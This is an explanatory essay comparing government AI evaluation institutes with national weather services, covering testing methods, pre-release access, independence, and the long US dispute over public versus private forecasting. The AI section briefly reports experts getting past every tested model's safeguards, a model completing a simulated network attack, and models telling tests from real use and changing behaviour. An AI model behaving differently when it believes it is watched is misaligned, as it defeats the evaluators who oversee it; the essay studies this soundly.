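# Public AI evaluation institutes and private AI companies, compared with national weather services

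## What public AI evaluation institutes do and how they could lose relevance

Public AI evaluation institutes are government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence models and report their findings. Britain opened the first in November 2023, the United States and Japan followed by early 2024, and several other countries have since set up similar bodies. A few have legal powers over AI companies, but most do not. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their rivals also test their own models before selling them, and they have more computing power, more specialists and earlier access than the institutes do. It is therefore unclear whether a public institute can form its own judgement or will end up repeating what the companies tell it. National weather services have faced a similar question for decades, because private forecasters work beside them and build on their data.

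### What the institutes test, and how

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the label passes to new systems every few months. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British institute, acknowledges that people disagree about the term and extends the institute's scope to narrower systems that could do great harm. The institute, which became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, still needs a rule for choosing what to test. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) proposes testing any system that looks likely to match or beat the best existing model, using the amount of computing power spent on training as a rough guide. AISI concedes that this rule could miss dangerous systems.

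An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The kind that takes the fewest resources is a set of questions marked by software, often with a second language model applying an expert's marking scheme. An agent evaluation gives the model tools and a multi-step task. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. A human uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who have only a tool such as a search engine. In 2024 AISI sorted these methods into tiers by the resources they require. The automated tests take a few days to run. If they produce a surprising result, the institute adds one or two weeks of manual work and then, for the most worrying cases, several weeks of full red-teaming or human studies.

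A low score on any of these tests may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the tester did not bring out its full ability. Elicitation is the work of bringing out that ability through tools, prompts, computing budget or extra training. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

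The computing budget for a test can alone change how capable a model appears. Testers measure this budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For *More compute, more capability* (2026), researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the same models increasingly large budgets on a set of hacking tasks. They estimated the longest task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. An institute limited to the smaller budget would have greatly underestimated these models. More compute doesn't help on every task, however. On a set of healthcare questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. Testers can also overestimate a model if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for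 scoring, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

Safeguard testing measures how much effort it takes to get past the protections that a company puts around a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's protections as the other's. They also found a way past the protections of every system they tested. A model's protections are separate from its abilities, so an evaluator may have to get past the protections to measure the abilities.

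Pre-release access is permission to test a model before the company makes it available to customers. It is valuable because the company can still strengthen a safeguard or delay the launch. The level of access varies. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) points out that sending questions to a model over the internet may not be enough for a thorough test, and that results depend on whether evaluators can look inside the model and whether they get it before or after its final tuning.

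### One evaluation from task to score

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic, could attack computer networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes each stage. The model solved 73% of the expert-level problems in AISI's existing set of self-contained hacking puzzles. Real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI had also built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", and divided a complete attack on it into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them.

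The testers told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and a budget of 100 million tokens, and ran ten attempts. The model completed the whole attack in three of them, which no model had done before. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can do the task, but the sample is small, and by the usual statistical standard it fits a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI also noted that nobody was defending the simulated network and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Scores were still rising when the tokens ran out, so the figures are a lower bound on what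 the model can do. The token budget had been decisive in this test too, since no model AISI tested had finished this attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The score was soon out of date. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the model had completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. It had also completed a second simulation that its predecessor had failed to complete.

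Tests like this one measure what a model can do when someone tells it to. It is harder to establish what the model would do unprompted, because some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of gaps in AI governance, reports that models make this distinction with accuracy as high as 80%.

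### Why governments set them up

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The Prime Minister announced the institute on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a parliamentary committee. The institute opened on 2 November, during an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups it with the American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical government bodies that have a clear safety mandate, focus on evaluations and lack regulatory powers. On 8 June 2026, Germany formally decided to found its own institute, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026).

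The British founding paper gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its case began with the state of testing in 2023, when the companies that built the strongest models ran most of the evaluations themselves, to no common standard. The UK government observed that no one outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results. Companies also could not do some of the work well on their own, because judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon can require secret knowledge that only governments hold.

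A regulator makes or enforces binding rules, and can typically demand documents, impose fines or take a product off the market. The founding paper ruled out that role for the institute, which would not certify systems as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. Three years later, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) still disclaimed any wish to mandate requirements for developers. The American tests of models' hacking abilities are also voluntary, under the framework described in Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The European Union's AI Office evaluates models as an institute does, but it is also a regulator that can request information from companies and impose sanctions.

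There is a reasonable case for giving the institutes no powers. Araujo and colleagues argue that this kept the first institutes small, quick and out of political fights, and that companies had reason to cooperate anyway because refusing might lead to stricter laws. But it also makes the institutes dependent on the companies. In Britain, access is at the companies' discretion, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds that if a company refuses, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public.

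### Pass-through, and four tests of relevance

A public body is a pass-through when its published judgement relies on the company's own data and tests, with little independent checking. If a developer sends an institute a table of its own results and the institute publishes a summary as a government document, readers will think that two organisations have examined the model when only the developer has. An institute can still do its job using company data if it reruns a sample of the company's tests and publishes the differences.

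An institute can become a pass-through without anyone acting in bad faith. It competes for engineers with companies that pay far more, works to the developer's launch date, and will want access to the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for stricter outside checks, reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products. Where assessors see more, developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what gets published.

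An institute can also lose relevance without becoming a pass-through, for instance if companies shut it out or nobody acts on its findings. Four tests cover the ways this can happen.

The first is whether the institute can see the actual model, in something close to its final form and early enough to matter. AISI lacked this access for 17 days in autumn 2026, after the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites the episode as proof that the institute cannot take access for granted.

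The next criterion is whether an institute can test independently, which means choosing its own tasks, doing its own elicitation, paying for enough computing and marking the answers itself. It would fail if it reran the developer's question set on the developer's machines within the developer's token limit.

An independent institute's work may still not be useful, so the third test is whether it adds something the company's own results lack. It could contribute secret knowledge about weapons or comparisons across companies. AISI had studied more than 30 systems by late 2025, while a developer rarely gets to test a rival's unreleased model. An institute would fail this test if it spent six weeks confirming a programming score already on the company's website, however careful its work.

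The last test is whether an institute's work can influence a decision, such as whether a company delays a launch, a minister legislates, or a hospital updates its software. An accurate report that came out a month after release and changed nobody's plans would fail this test.

An institute can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A pass-through may have plenty of influence, which is dangerous because officials then act on a company's claims believing that someone has checked them. An institute can also have some influence without seeing any unreleased model. For example, several other national institutes use AISI's free testing software, Inspect, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States.

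### The weather forecasting chain

Producing a weather forecast takes five steps. The first is observation. Satellites, balloons, ground stations, radar, ships and aircraft measure temperature, pressure, wind and moisture. These measurements are dense over Europe and sparse over the southern oceans, and all of them contain errors.

The second step turns them into an estimate of the present state of the whole atmosphere. Forecasters take a short forecast from a few hours earlier and correct it with the new observations, a method called data assimilation. For a single temperature the rule is simple:

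estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

Here K is the forecast's error variance divided by the sum of the forecast's and the observation's error variances. If the short forecast gives 10°C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 12°C with a typical error of 1 degree, then K is 4/5 and the estimate is 11.6°C. The estimate is closer to the thermometer's reading because the thermometer's typical error is smaller. A real system does this for many millions of values at once, and uses a reading in one place to correct estimates in others.

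In the third step, a forecast model starts from that estimate and calculates how the atmosphere will change. Traditional models run on supercomputers and use the laws of physics to calculate a few minutes of weather at a time. In the fourth step, forecasters at the national service study the output and warn the public of floods, storms or heatwaves. In the fifth step, private companies tailor the general forecast to individual customers, such as by advising an airline when to reroute its flights or telling a wind farm how much power it will produce tomorrow.

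Governments have usually run the first four steps and private companies the fifth. Observing the whole planet is expensive and benefits everyone, so countries share the cost and much of the data, and most want a single official source of information when lives are at risk. The division has never been strict. Airlines supply measurements from their aircraft, some companies sell satellite data, and a few run their own forecast models.

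This history makes weather a natural precedent for AI testing. Public bodies and private companies have long forecast the same weather, often for the same people, and governments have repeatedly had to decide which steps to keep in public hands as the companies improved. The four tests carry over easily to a weather service: whether it observes the atmosphere itself, whether it can make a forecast without a company's help, whether its forecasts contain information that commercial ones lack, and whether a town evacuates when it issues a warning.

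## The US National Weather Service and private forecasters

The National Weather Service issues the official forecasts and warnings for the United States. It is part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a Commerce Department agency that also runs the country's weather satellites. Private forecasters use data from both the Weather Service and the satellites. Their combined annual revenue rose from about $200 million in 1995 to about $1 billion by 2005. As they grew, they pressed the government to say which work it would leave to them.

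### The promise not to compete

In January 1991, the National Weather Service promised not to compete when a service "is currently provided or can be provided by commercial enterprises", unless a law required it to do the work. It made this promise in its *1991 Policy Statement on the Weather Service/Private Sector Roles* (1991), which it wrote with the privatization branch of the White House budget office.

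Under the policy, the service kept the work that everyone else depended on: collecting observations, exchanging them with other countries, running national and global forecast models, and warning the public about dangerous weather. Companies would use this information to make forecasts for particular customers. The service would also be the single "official" voice on storms and floods, so that people in danger didn't have to choose between conflicting warnings. One commenter on the draft saw that phrase as a threat to free speech. The service replied that companies could still comment on its warnings, provided the public could tell those comments from the official warnings.

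The words "can be provided" caused most of the later trouble. During the consultation, someone had suggested a narrower rule that would keep the service out of areas where private services were already available. The final wording also covered services that companies could offer but didn't. A company can forecast tomorrow's temperature in Ohio, so on a literal reading the service had promised to stop forecasting it. Yet the same statement listed general forecasts for the public among the service's duties. A company that thought the service had broken its promise could complain to the head of the service.

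In 1995 the government put the policy into practice by handing over forecasts for farmers and some of its forecasts for planned fires to private forecasters. The Commerce Department (1995) expected to save $3.3 million. Companies that are able to provide a service may not find it worthwhile, however. A review eight years later found that some state governments had taken over the discontinued farm forecasts but others had not. Florida, for example, built its own automated network of weather stations.

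### *Fair Weather* and the move to a process

That review was *Fair Weather* (2003), by a committee of the National Research Council, part of the American national academies. By then the service could give everyone its forecasts online at little extra cost, and federal law encouraged it to do so. The committee noted that any policy discouraging wide electronic publication would conflict with the Paperwork Reduction Act.

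The companies selling specialized forecasts, which numbered 400 or more according to the Associated Press' *Weather Service Conflicts with Private Industry*, felt cheated. One told the committee that it had developed an index of ultraviolet radiation when the government had none, and that the service had then rushed out its own. Its complaint, which the National Academies published in an appendix, was that taxpayers had paid to recreate something that already existed. However, the committee received little quantitative evidence that the service had cost any company money.

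Its main objection to the 1991 policy was that being able to do a job is a poor test of who should do it. Companies could do much of the service's legitimate work, so under this test the service would give up far too much. Companies could also offer many services but chose not to, because their staff and money would earn more elsewhere. The government may also have good public reasons to do something that a company already does.

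Some companies accepted the government gathering and sharing data but wanted it to stop publishing forecasts. The committee pointed out that forecasters must predict the weather before they can decide whether to issue a warning. Taxpayers have already paid for the forecast by then, so it makes economic sense to let them see it. I find no good reply from the companies' side, at least for general forecasts.

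The argument doesn't apply to extra work for a single customer, and the committee sided with the companies on such work. It criticized a local office for offering specialized services to newspapers, and said that customers with special needs should pay a company to meet them. It also told the companies to expect the government to adopt tools once they became common. For example, private firms were the first to use color graphics in forecasting, and the committee regarded the service's later use of them as catching up.

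Any list of who does what would soon be out of date, so the committee recommended a process for making decisions case by case. The service would consult everyone affected, take advice from an independent committee that included companies and academics, and develop a way to drop products the public didn't need. The committee also doubted the quality of some of the service's products. One of its computer systems converted volunteers' reports of "pea" or "marble" hail into sizes precise to a hundredth of an inch. Another forecast single temperatures seven days ahead without indicating how uncertain they were.

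NOAA adopted a process-based policy in December 2004, after receiving 1,473 comments on a draft. *NAO 216-112*, the order that sets out the policy, commits the agency to publish its data in open formats, consult before it starts or ends a significant service, and treat similar customers alike. It contains no general promise to avoid competing with private companies. John Toohey Morales, who led an association of industrial meteorologists, argued on the companies' behalf in Route Fifty's *NOAA updates policy on weather info dissemination* (2004) that nobody wants to spend heavily on a consumer service only for an agency to launch a similar one. Ari Schwartz of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, replied that the public shouldn't have to pay twice for weather information.

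In 2005, NOAA tried to reassure the companies by proposing to avoid duplication and competition "in areas not related to the NOAA mission". It received 139 comments, of which 119 opposed restricting or privatizing its services. The commenters were not a random sample of the public, but the companies had clearly failed to persuade the people who took an interest. One commenter asked how any information that NOAA collected could be unrelated to its mission. The final policy of January 2006 kept the phrase and added that "cooperation, not competition" best serves the public.

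The weakness of this approach is that NOAA runs the consultation, hears the complaints and makes the decision. A company that loses can do little about it except lobby Congress.

### The 2005 Santorum bill

On April 14, 2005, Senator Rick Santorum of Pennsylvania introduced the *National Weather Services Duties Act of 2005* (S. 786), which would have restored the 1991 promise and made it law. The bill would have barred the government from providing any weather product or service that a company provided or could provide, except severe weather forecasts and warnings. It also made exceptions for international aviation agreements and for anything the Commerce Secretary found companies unwilling or unable to supply.

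The bill listed "core forecast information" and data collection among the service's duties, but its exemption from the ban covered only severe weather. It also defined a product broadly enough to include any device that senses the weather, such as a thermometer. Masters (2005), in *National Weather Service forecasts to be banned?*, warned that ordinary government forecasts might soon be illegal. Masters had himself co-founded a private forecasting company, Weather Underground.

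AccuWeather, one of the largest private forecasters, was based in Santorum's state. Its executive vice president, Barry Lee Myers, said the 1991 policy had led to rapid growth in commercial weather services. He also objected to the government subsidizing other industries. He asked in Nextgov's *Santorum* (2005), if a power company needs special weather information, "why do they get it for free?" Myers said AccuWeather did not object to the National Weather Service putting its information on the internet. Santorum added that duplicating commercial products distracted the service from its main work of observing the weather and warning people about it.

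Another argument for the bill was fairness. Weather affects crop and fuel prices, and the bill would have stopped government employees from passing on valuable information before the public received it. After Hurricane Katrina struck that August, supporters said the bill would make the service more forthcoming and stop it from favoring some broadcasters, according to Next TV's *Storm Clouds Over Washington*.

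Opponents again objected to paying twice. The service had cost taxpayers $782 million the year before, according to ABC News' *Storm Brewing Over Weather Service Access* (2005), and the companies used its data in their own products. Phil Boyer, president of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, checked the service's website before flying his small plane and said that weather was a factor in 40% of fatalities. His association argued in its *National Weather Service Duties Act of 2005* that the bill looked like an attempt by commercial vendors to remove a competitor. Boyer's example also shows why safety is hard to separate from routine forecasting, since low cloud that nobody on the ground would call severe can kill a pilot.

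The bill died in committee. Myers had a reasonable point about tailored services for businesses that can afford to pay, and *Fair Weather* had made much the same point. But the bill went far beyond such services and would have revived the test that the National Research Council had rejected two years earlier.

### What happened when European services charged

The argument about paying twice is especially strong in the United States because federal government works have no copyright there, so anyone may reuse the service's data. Many European governments instead treated weather data as something their services could sell.

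Britain's Met Office became a trading fund in 1996, which meant it had to cover its costs from what customers paid. It sold data and forecasts, and the government bought the public forecasts on citizens' behalf. The argument for this arrangement was that users would bear more of the cost and the Met Office would respond to what they wanted. But the Met Office still depended on the government financially, because public bodies remained its main customers. Commercial income was also less secure than it looked. In 2015 the Met Office lost its contract with the BBC, which it had supplied with forecasts since the 1920s, and a year later the BBC chose the private company MeteoGroup to replace it.

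Charging for raw data was worse for competition. A private forecaster had to buy the data from a public body that was also its rival and had an obvious incentive to set a high price or awkward terms. Britain's Office of Fair Trading identified this problem in 2006 across public bodies that sold information. The Dutch weather service, KNMI, had dealt with it in 1999 by moving its commercial work into a separate company. KNMI gave up a source of income but no longer had a reason to favor its own sales department over other buyers.

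Peter Weiss, who worked for the US National Weather Service, estimated in 2002 that America's private weather industry was about ten times the size of Europe's. He attributed much of the difference to open data. Weiss was defending his employer's policy, and Europe's many languages and national markets must also have held companies back. But the two economies were similar in size, and a tenfold gap is hard to explain without Europe's charges for weather data.

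European governments have since moved toward the American approach. Germany opened most of its weather service's data in 2017, and an EU regulation has required member states to release important weather data for free since June 2024. Finished forecasts remained in dispute. In 2020, after the private forecaster WetterOnline sued, Germany's highest civil court ruled that the national service could give away weather warnings in its app but not general forecasts, which is roughly the restriction AccuWeather had failed to get from Congress.

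### The 1995 rule on exchanging data

Charging for data also threatened the exchange of observations between countries, which global forecasts depend on because no country can make all the measurements itself. If Britain sold its data while the United States gave the same data away, an American company could get British observations for free and undercut the Met Office in London. The United States had anticipated this in its 1991 policy, asking companies to help ensure that data from the National Weather Service were not used against foreign weather agencies in their own countries.

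In 1995, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather, reached a compromise, Resolution 40, that divided data into two classes. Members had to share "essential" data, which every country needs to protect life and property, without charge or conditions. They were also supposed to share "additional" data, but could restrict its commercial use abroad. Researchers and teachers could get both kinds free for noncommercial work.

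The compromise let countries keep sharing observations while their governments disagreed about selling them. Its weakness was that each country had considerable freedom to decide which data counted as "additional". In 2021 the WMO replaced it with a broader policy under which members must share "core" data freely and should share "recommended" data.

### Hurricane Sandy and the better European model

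Open data helped America's private forecasters, but it did not give the country the best forecasts. Hurricane Sandy, which struck New Jersey on October 29, 2012, is an example. About a week before landfall, the model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) showed the storm turning left from the Atlantic into the northeastern United States. The American global model showed it curving out to sea, as storms in that area usually do, until about four or five days before landfall.

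Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center could consult the European model as well as their own, and their official forecasts pointed to the right stretch of coast several days ahead. The National Weather Service's reputation still suffered, because its main model had missed the most important feature of a major storm and television viewers learned that a European model had got it right.

The European model divided the atmosphere into cells about 16 kilometers across, compared with about 27 for the American one. ECMWF also had more computing power for its global forecasts and a more advanced method of data assimilation. Critics such as the meteorologist Cliff Mass had complained about America's shortage of computing power before Sandy formed.

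Computing power was probably not the main reason for the error in the Sandy forecast. The meteorologist Nicholas Bassill later simulated the storm in a separate model and changed the formulas that represent clusters of thunderstorms. The simulated storm moved toward land with one set of formulas and out to sea with another. The choice of formulas mattered more than resolution or the starting data. A single storm is also weak evidence of a model's overall quality. In January 2015 the European model predicted far more snow for New York City than fell, and the American model did better. ECMWF's years-long lead in average scores was stronger evidence against the American model.

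Congress responded by putting $25 million from its Sandy relief law toward a $44.5 million computing contract, which helped the service increase its operational computing power about tenfold by early 2016. The service reduced the model's cells to about 13 kilometers in 2015. In 2019 it replaced the model's core, the part that calculates how air moves. A law signed that January set up a center through which outside scientists could help improve the model. The service's forecasts got better, but so did ECMWF's, and the European model kept its lead on average.

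The better forecast came from another public body, not a private company. That body had the support of 34 countries and charged companies for its data. The service still had its own observations and model and could form its own judgement, but its global model had become less useful than one its forecasters could get elsewhere. A public body can therefore keep its independence and legal status but lose standing if it lacks the computing and research to keep up.

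### Buying observations from companies

In 2017 Congress opened weather observation, the first step in forecasting, to more private business. The Weather Research and Forecasting Innovation Act (U.S. Congress, *115th Congress Public Law 25*) allowed the Commerce Department to buy weather data from companies and authorized $6 million a year for satellite data trials through 2020. AccuWeather supported the act. Myers had testified for the legislation three times since 2013, according to Pork Business' *Weather Research and Forecasting Innovation Act of 2017 Passed Into Law*.

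The act required NOAA to publish technical standards for commercial data, then hold an open competition for a trial contract. Within three years, the agency had to report how much the data improved forecasts and whether they were reliable and worth the price. NOAA was to buy data that met the standards where doing so was suitable and cost-effective. Before planning a new satellite system of its own, it also had to consider whether a company could meet its needs. The act required NOAA to avoid unnecessary duplication, but also to follow Resolution 40 and plan how to guarantee public access to data that forecasts depend on.

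The first successful product was radio occultation. A small satellite picks up signals that GPS and similar satellites send through the atmosphere. The air bends the signals, and the amount of bending reveals temperature, humidity and pressure at different heights. NOAA ran two rounds of trials between 2016 and 2020, then signed two-year contracts totaling $23 million with Spire Global and GeoOptics. It began using the purchased data in its operational forecasts on May 20, 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NOAA's Commercial Data Program* (2024).

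Funding for the program grew from $3 million in 2016 to $27.5 million in 2024, which was still less than half a percent of NOAA's budget. Yet by December 2024, data bought by NOAA and its European counterpart made up nearly half of the radio occultation data that weather models used, according to NOAA (2025). NOAA planned to buy more as its own COSMIC-2 satellites wore out.

Both NOAA and the companies found the market difficult. Some companies said that contracts of less than a year made it almost impossible to invest in satellites. NOAA feared that long contracts would shut out newcomers and leave it with a single seller. Only three major companies could supply radio occultation data, so it was hard to establish a fair price. By May 2024, NOAA had found no other kind of commercial satellite data that met its operational needs.

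The trials protected NOAA from paying for data that didn't help, because it could run its own model with and without a company's observations and measure the difference instead of relying on the seller's claims. That protection depends on NOAA keeping a model and the staff to run such tests. The trials offer less protection against a price rise or a supplier's bankruptcy once the public satellites are gone. Two bills introduced in 2025 would give the purchasing program a permanent basis in law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Weather Act Reauthorization Act of 2025 (H.R. 3816 and H.R. 5089)*.

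### Staff cuts and missing balloons since 2025

The Trump administration began cutting NOAA's staff in early 2025 through dismissals and buyouts. The weather service lost about 15% of its employees, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data*. Senator Maria Cantwell said NOAA as a whole had lost nearly 1,900 people by July 2025, as reported in Roll Call's *Trump's proposed NOAA cuts meet Senate appropriators' opposition* (2025). NOAA reports that its full-time posts fell from over 12,200 in 2024 to just over 11,000 in 2026, after some rehiring.

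Weather balloon launches were among the early cuts. Stations around the world release balloons at the same two times each day to measure temperature, humidity and wind as they rise through the atmosphere. Pillion (2025), in *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs*, reported that the service began reducing launches in March 2025 because it lacked staff. By 2026, large parts of the central and western United States were missing the morning launch for months at a time. Many stations launched a balloon later in the day, too late for the morning's forecasts.

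On an April evening in 2026, five tornadoes struck near Kansas City, and one hit the town of Ottawa. The local office's afternoon forecast had given no chance of tornadoes. Dineen (2026), in *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season*, reports that stations in the region had missed or delayed several weather balloon launches that morning, which could have contributed to the error. Nobody can be sure, because forecasters also miss tornadoes when they have complete data. A spokesperson for the service said NOAA's models showed "no evidence of degradation".

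That defense may be correct but incomplete. Satellites and aircraft supply far more measurements than balloons do, but a global average can hide a local gap. In *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites*, the meteorologist Gerard (2026) describes the evidence of harm to the models as mixed. Gerard was more confident about the effect on forecasters, who compare a model with fresh observations before deciding whether to trust it. Many had lost confidence in both their analyses and the models.

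The service ordered its offices to resume weather balloon launches every 12 hours, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service ordered to resume twice-daily weather balloon launches*. From November 1, 2026, the morning map was almost complete again outside Alaska. The service had also begun hiring for hundreds of vacancies and reorganizing its offices, according to Harvey (2026), in *National Weather Service in 'transition' as hurricane season begins*. Most of the openings were entry-level, so the new staff will need years to gain the experience of those who left.

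Companies offer a partial substitute for the missing launches. WindBorne Systems makes balloons that can stay up for days and change height to catch different winds, and the service is exploring how to use their data. Gerard welcomes them as a supplement to the public network. Replacing the network with them would be riskier, because a company decides where its balloons fly and can stop flying them if the contract ends. Regular measurements from the same places over decades also help scientists detect changes in the climate.

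### Proposals to commercialize the service

Some conservatives want to go much further. *Mandate for Leadership*, the Heritage Foundation's 2023 policy plan for Project 2025, proposed breaking up NOAA and having the weather service "fully commercialize its forecasting operations" and concentrate on gathering data. The best argument for this is that most Americans already get their forecasts from companies, and that competition rewards accuracy in a way that an agency's budget does not. But those companies rely heavily on public models as well as public data, and a business has less reason to serve a poor rural county than to serve an airline. AccuWeather rejected the proposal in 2024, though its executives had argued for decades that the government competed with them unfairly.

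The administration's budgets have not followed that plan. For 2026, the administration asked for less money for every main office of NOAA except the weather service, and proposed to abolish the research office. Congress kept the office and gave NOAA $6.1 billion, $1.6 billion more than the administration wanted. The weather service's funding rose by 8% and the research office's fell by nearly 10%, partly because Congress moved some programs from the research office to the weather service. Congress also ordered the service to "maintain staffing levels", according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2026 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026).

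The 2027 request was similar. It would raise the weather service's budget by $8 million to $1.368 billion while cutting NOAA as a whole to $4.54 billion, according to Hill Heat's *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). NOAA promised in *The President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) to use partnerships to encourage innovation in the weather and space industries. According to AIP, members of the House science committee objected that the cuts would leave the country less prepared for extreme weather. The House appropriations committee instead backed $5.8 billion for NOAA, kept the research office and said weather service staffing should have priority. The Senate had not introduced its own bill by late July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations*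 (2026).

The administration says that abolishing the research office would bring science closer to daily forecasting. Its plan would move some of the office's programs into the weather service but end funding for the office's laboratories. One of them, the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton, developed the core that the service put into its global model in 2019 to catch up with the Europeans.

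## AI weather models built on public data

From 2022, researchers at Google and at Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, trained neural networks that beat ECMWF's physics-based model at forecasting the world's weather several days ahead. Earlier versions of that model had forecast Hurricane Sandy better than the American one. The networks could produce a forecast in minutes on a single chip. Both companies trained them on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF had built with public money and released for free. The networks also needed an up-to-date estimate of current weather to start each forecast, and public bodies supplied that too.

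### How ECMWF estimates the atmosphere

Take again the forecast of 10°C, with an error variance of 4, and the thermometer reading of 12°C, with an error variance of 1. Data assimilation can also combine them by looking for the temperature x that disagrees least with both, after dividing each squared disagreement by its variance:

J(x) = (x − 10)²/4 + (x − 12)²/1

J is smallest at 11.6°C. If the two errors are independent, the variance of this estimate is 1/(1/4 + 1/1) = 0.8. The thermometer's variance alone is 1, so even a mediocre forecast improves a good measurement.

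One thermometer can also correct the forecast for places that have none. Suppose forecast errors at the thermometer and in a nearby town tend to have the same sign, with a covariance of 2. The town's forecast moves by 2/(4 + 1) of the 2-degree gap between the forecast and the thermometer reading, or 0.8 degrees. In the same way, readings from a single ship can improve the estimate for a large patch of ocean.

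ECMWF uses four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), which minimizes a version of J with many millions of unknowns. It searches for the starting state from which the forecast model, run over several hours, comes closest to the observations made during those hours. Each attempt runs the model forward and then traces the errors backward. The result combines a previous forecast with about 60 million observations, according to ECMWF (2025). This process takes roughly 40% of the computing in ECMWF's daily operations, according to *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026).

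ECMWF keeps its old estimates, but it has changed its model and methods many times, so the archive contains jumps that the weather didn't cause. A reanalysis removes most of these jumps by running one version of the system over all the old observations. ERA5 is a reanalysis that covers every hour back to 1940, on a grid with cells about 31 kilometers across. ECMWF produces it for Copernicus, the European Union's climate service, and anyone, including companies, can download it for free.

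ERA5 is still an estimate, with known biases in rainfall and surface temperature, and it is weaker for the decades before satellites. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026), by a group at ECMWF, reports that ERA5 also uses less than 5% of the available observations.

### How a network learns from ERA5

GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model from 2022, works in the usual way. During training, the network receives ERA5 data on the atmosphere at two times six hours apart, such as midnight and 6 a.m. on a day in 1994, and predicts the atmosphere at noon. The training program compares the prediction with the ERA5 data for noon, squares the errors, and slightly adjusts the network's millions of internal numbers to reduce them. GraphCast's 39 years of training data contain about 57,000 six-hour steps. To forecast ten days ahead, the network makes 40 predictions in a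 row, using its earlier predictions as input.

The network isn't given the equations of motion, but it learns from a physics model indirectly, because one helped to make ERA5. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) describes networks of this type as "reanalysis emulators rather than standalone forecasting systems". An emulator can still beat the kind of model it learned from because ECMWF has already corrected ERA5's estimate for noon with observations from around noon. The network therefore trains on a more accurate estimate than the physics model could have predicted at 6 a.m.

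Newcomers caught up so fast because they could train on data that ECMWF and its member states had spent decades building. Google trained GraphCast in about four weeks on 32 of its own chips, a small job for a company of its size.

### Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and GenCast

One researcher, Ryan Keisler, gave the first convincing demonstration of an AI weather model in early 2022, when he trained a network on ERA5. *Skillful weather predictions from observations alone* (McNally, Alexe and colleagues, 2025), also from ECMWF, begins its short history of the field with Keisler's work.

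Huawei followed in November with *Pangu-Weather* (2022). Its researchers trained separate networks on 39 years of ERA5 for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, because a week's forecast accumulates less error in a few long steps than in many short ones. They reported lower errors than ECMWF's main single forecast for every variable they compared, up to a week ahead. However, Pangu-Weather did not forecast rain. The tests also started from ERA5, which ECMWF publishes with a delay of several days, so a working forecaster would have had to start from other data.

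*GraphCast* (2022) compared its model with the same ECMWF forecast more broadly, on 1,380 targets, each a combination of a variable, a height and a lead time. The model was more accurate on 90% of them. Most of the targets where it was less accurate were in the stratosphere, above nearly all the weather people experience. The 90% figure doesn't measure how much better the model was, and neighboring targets are far from independent.

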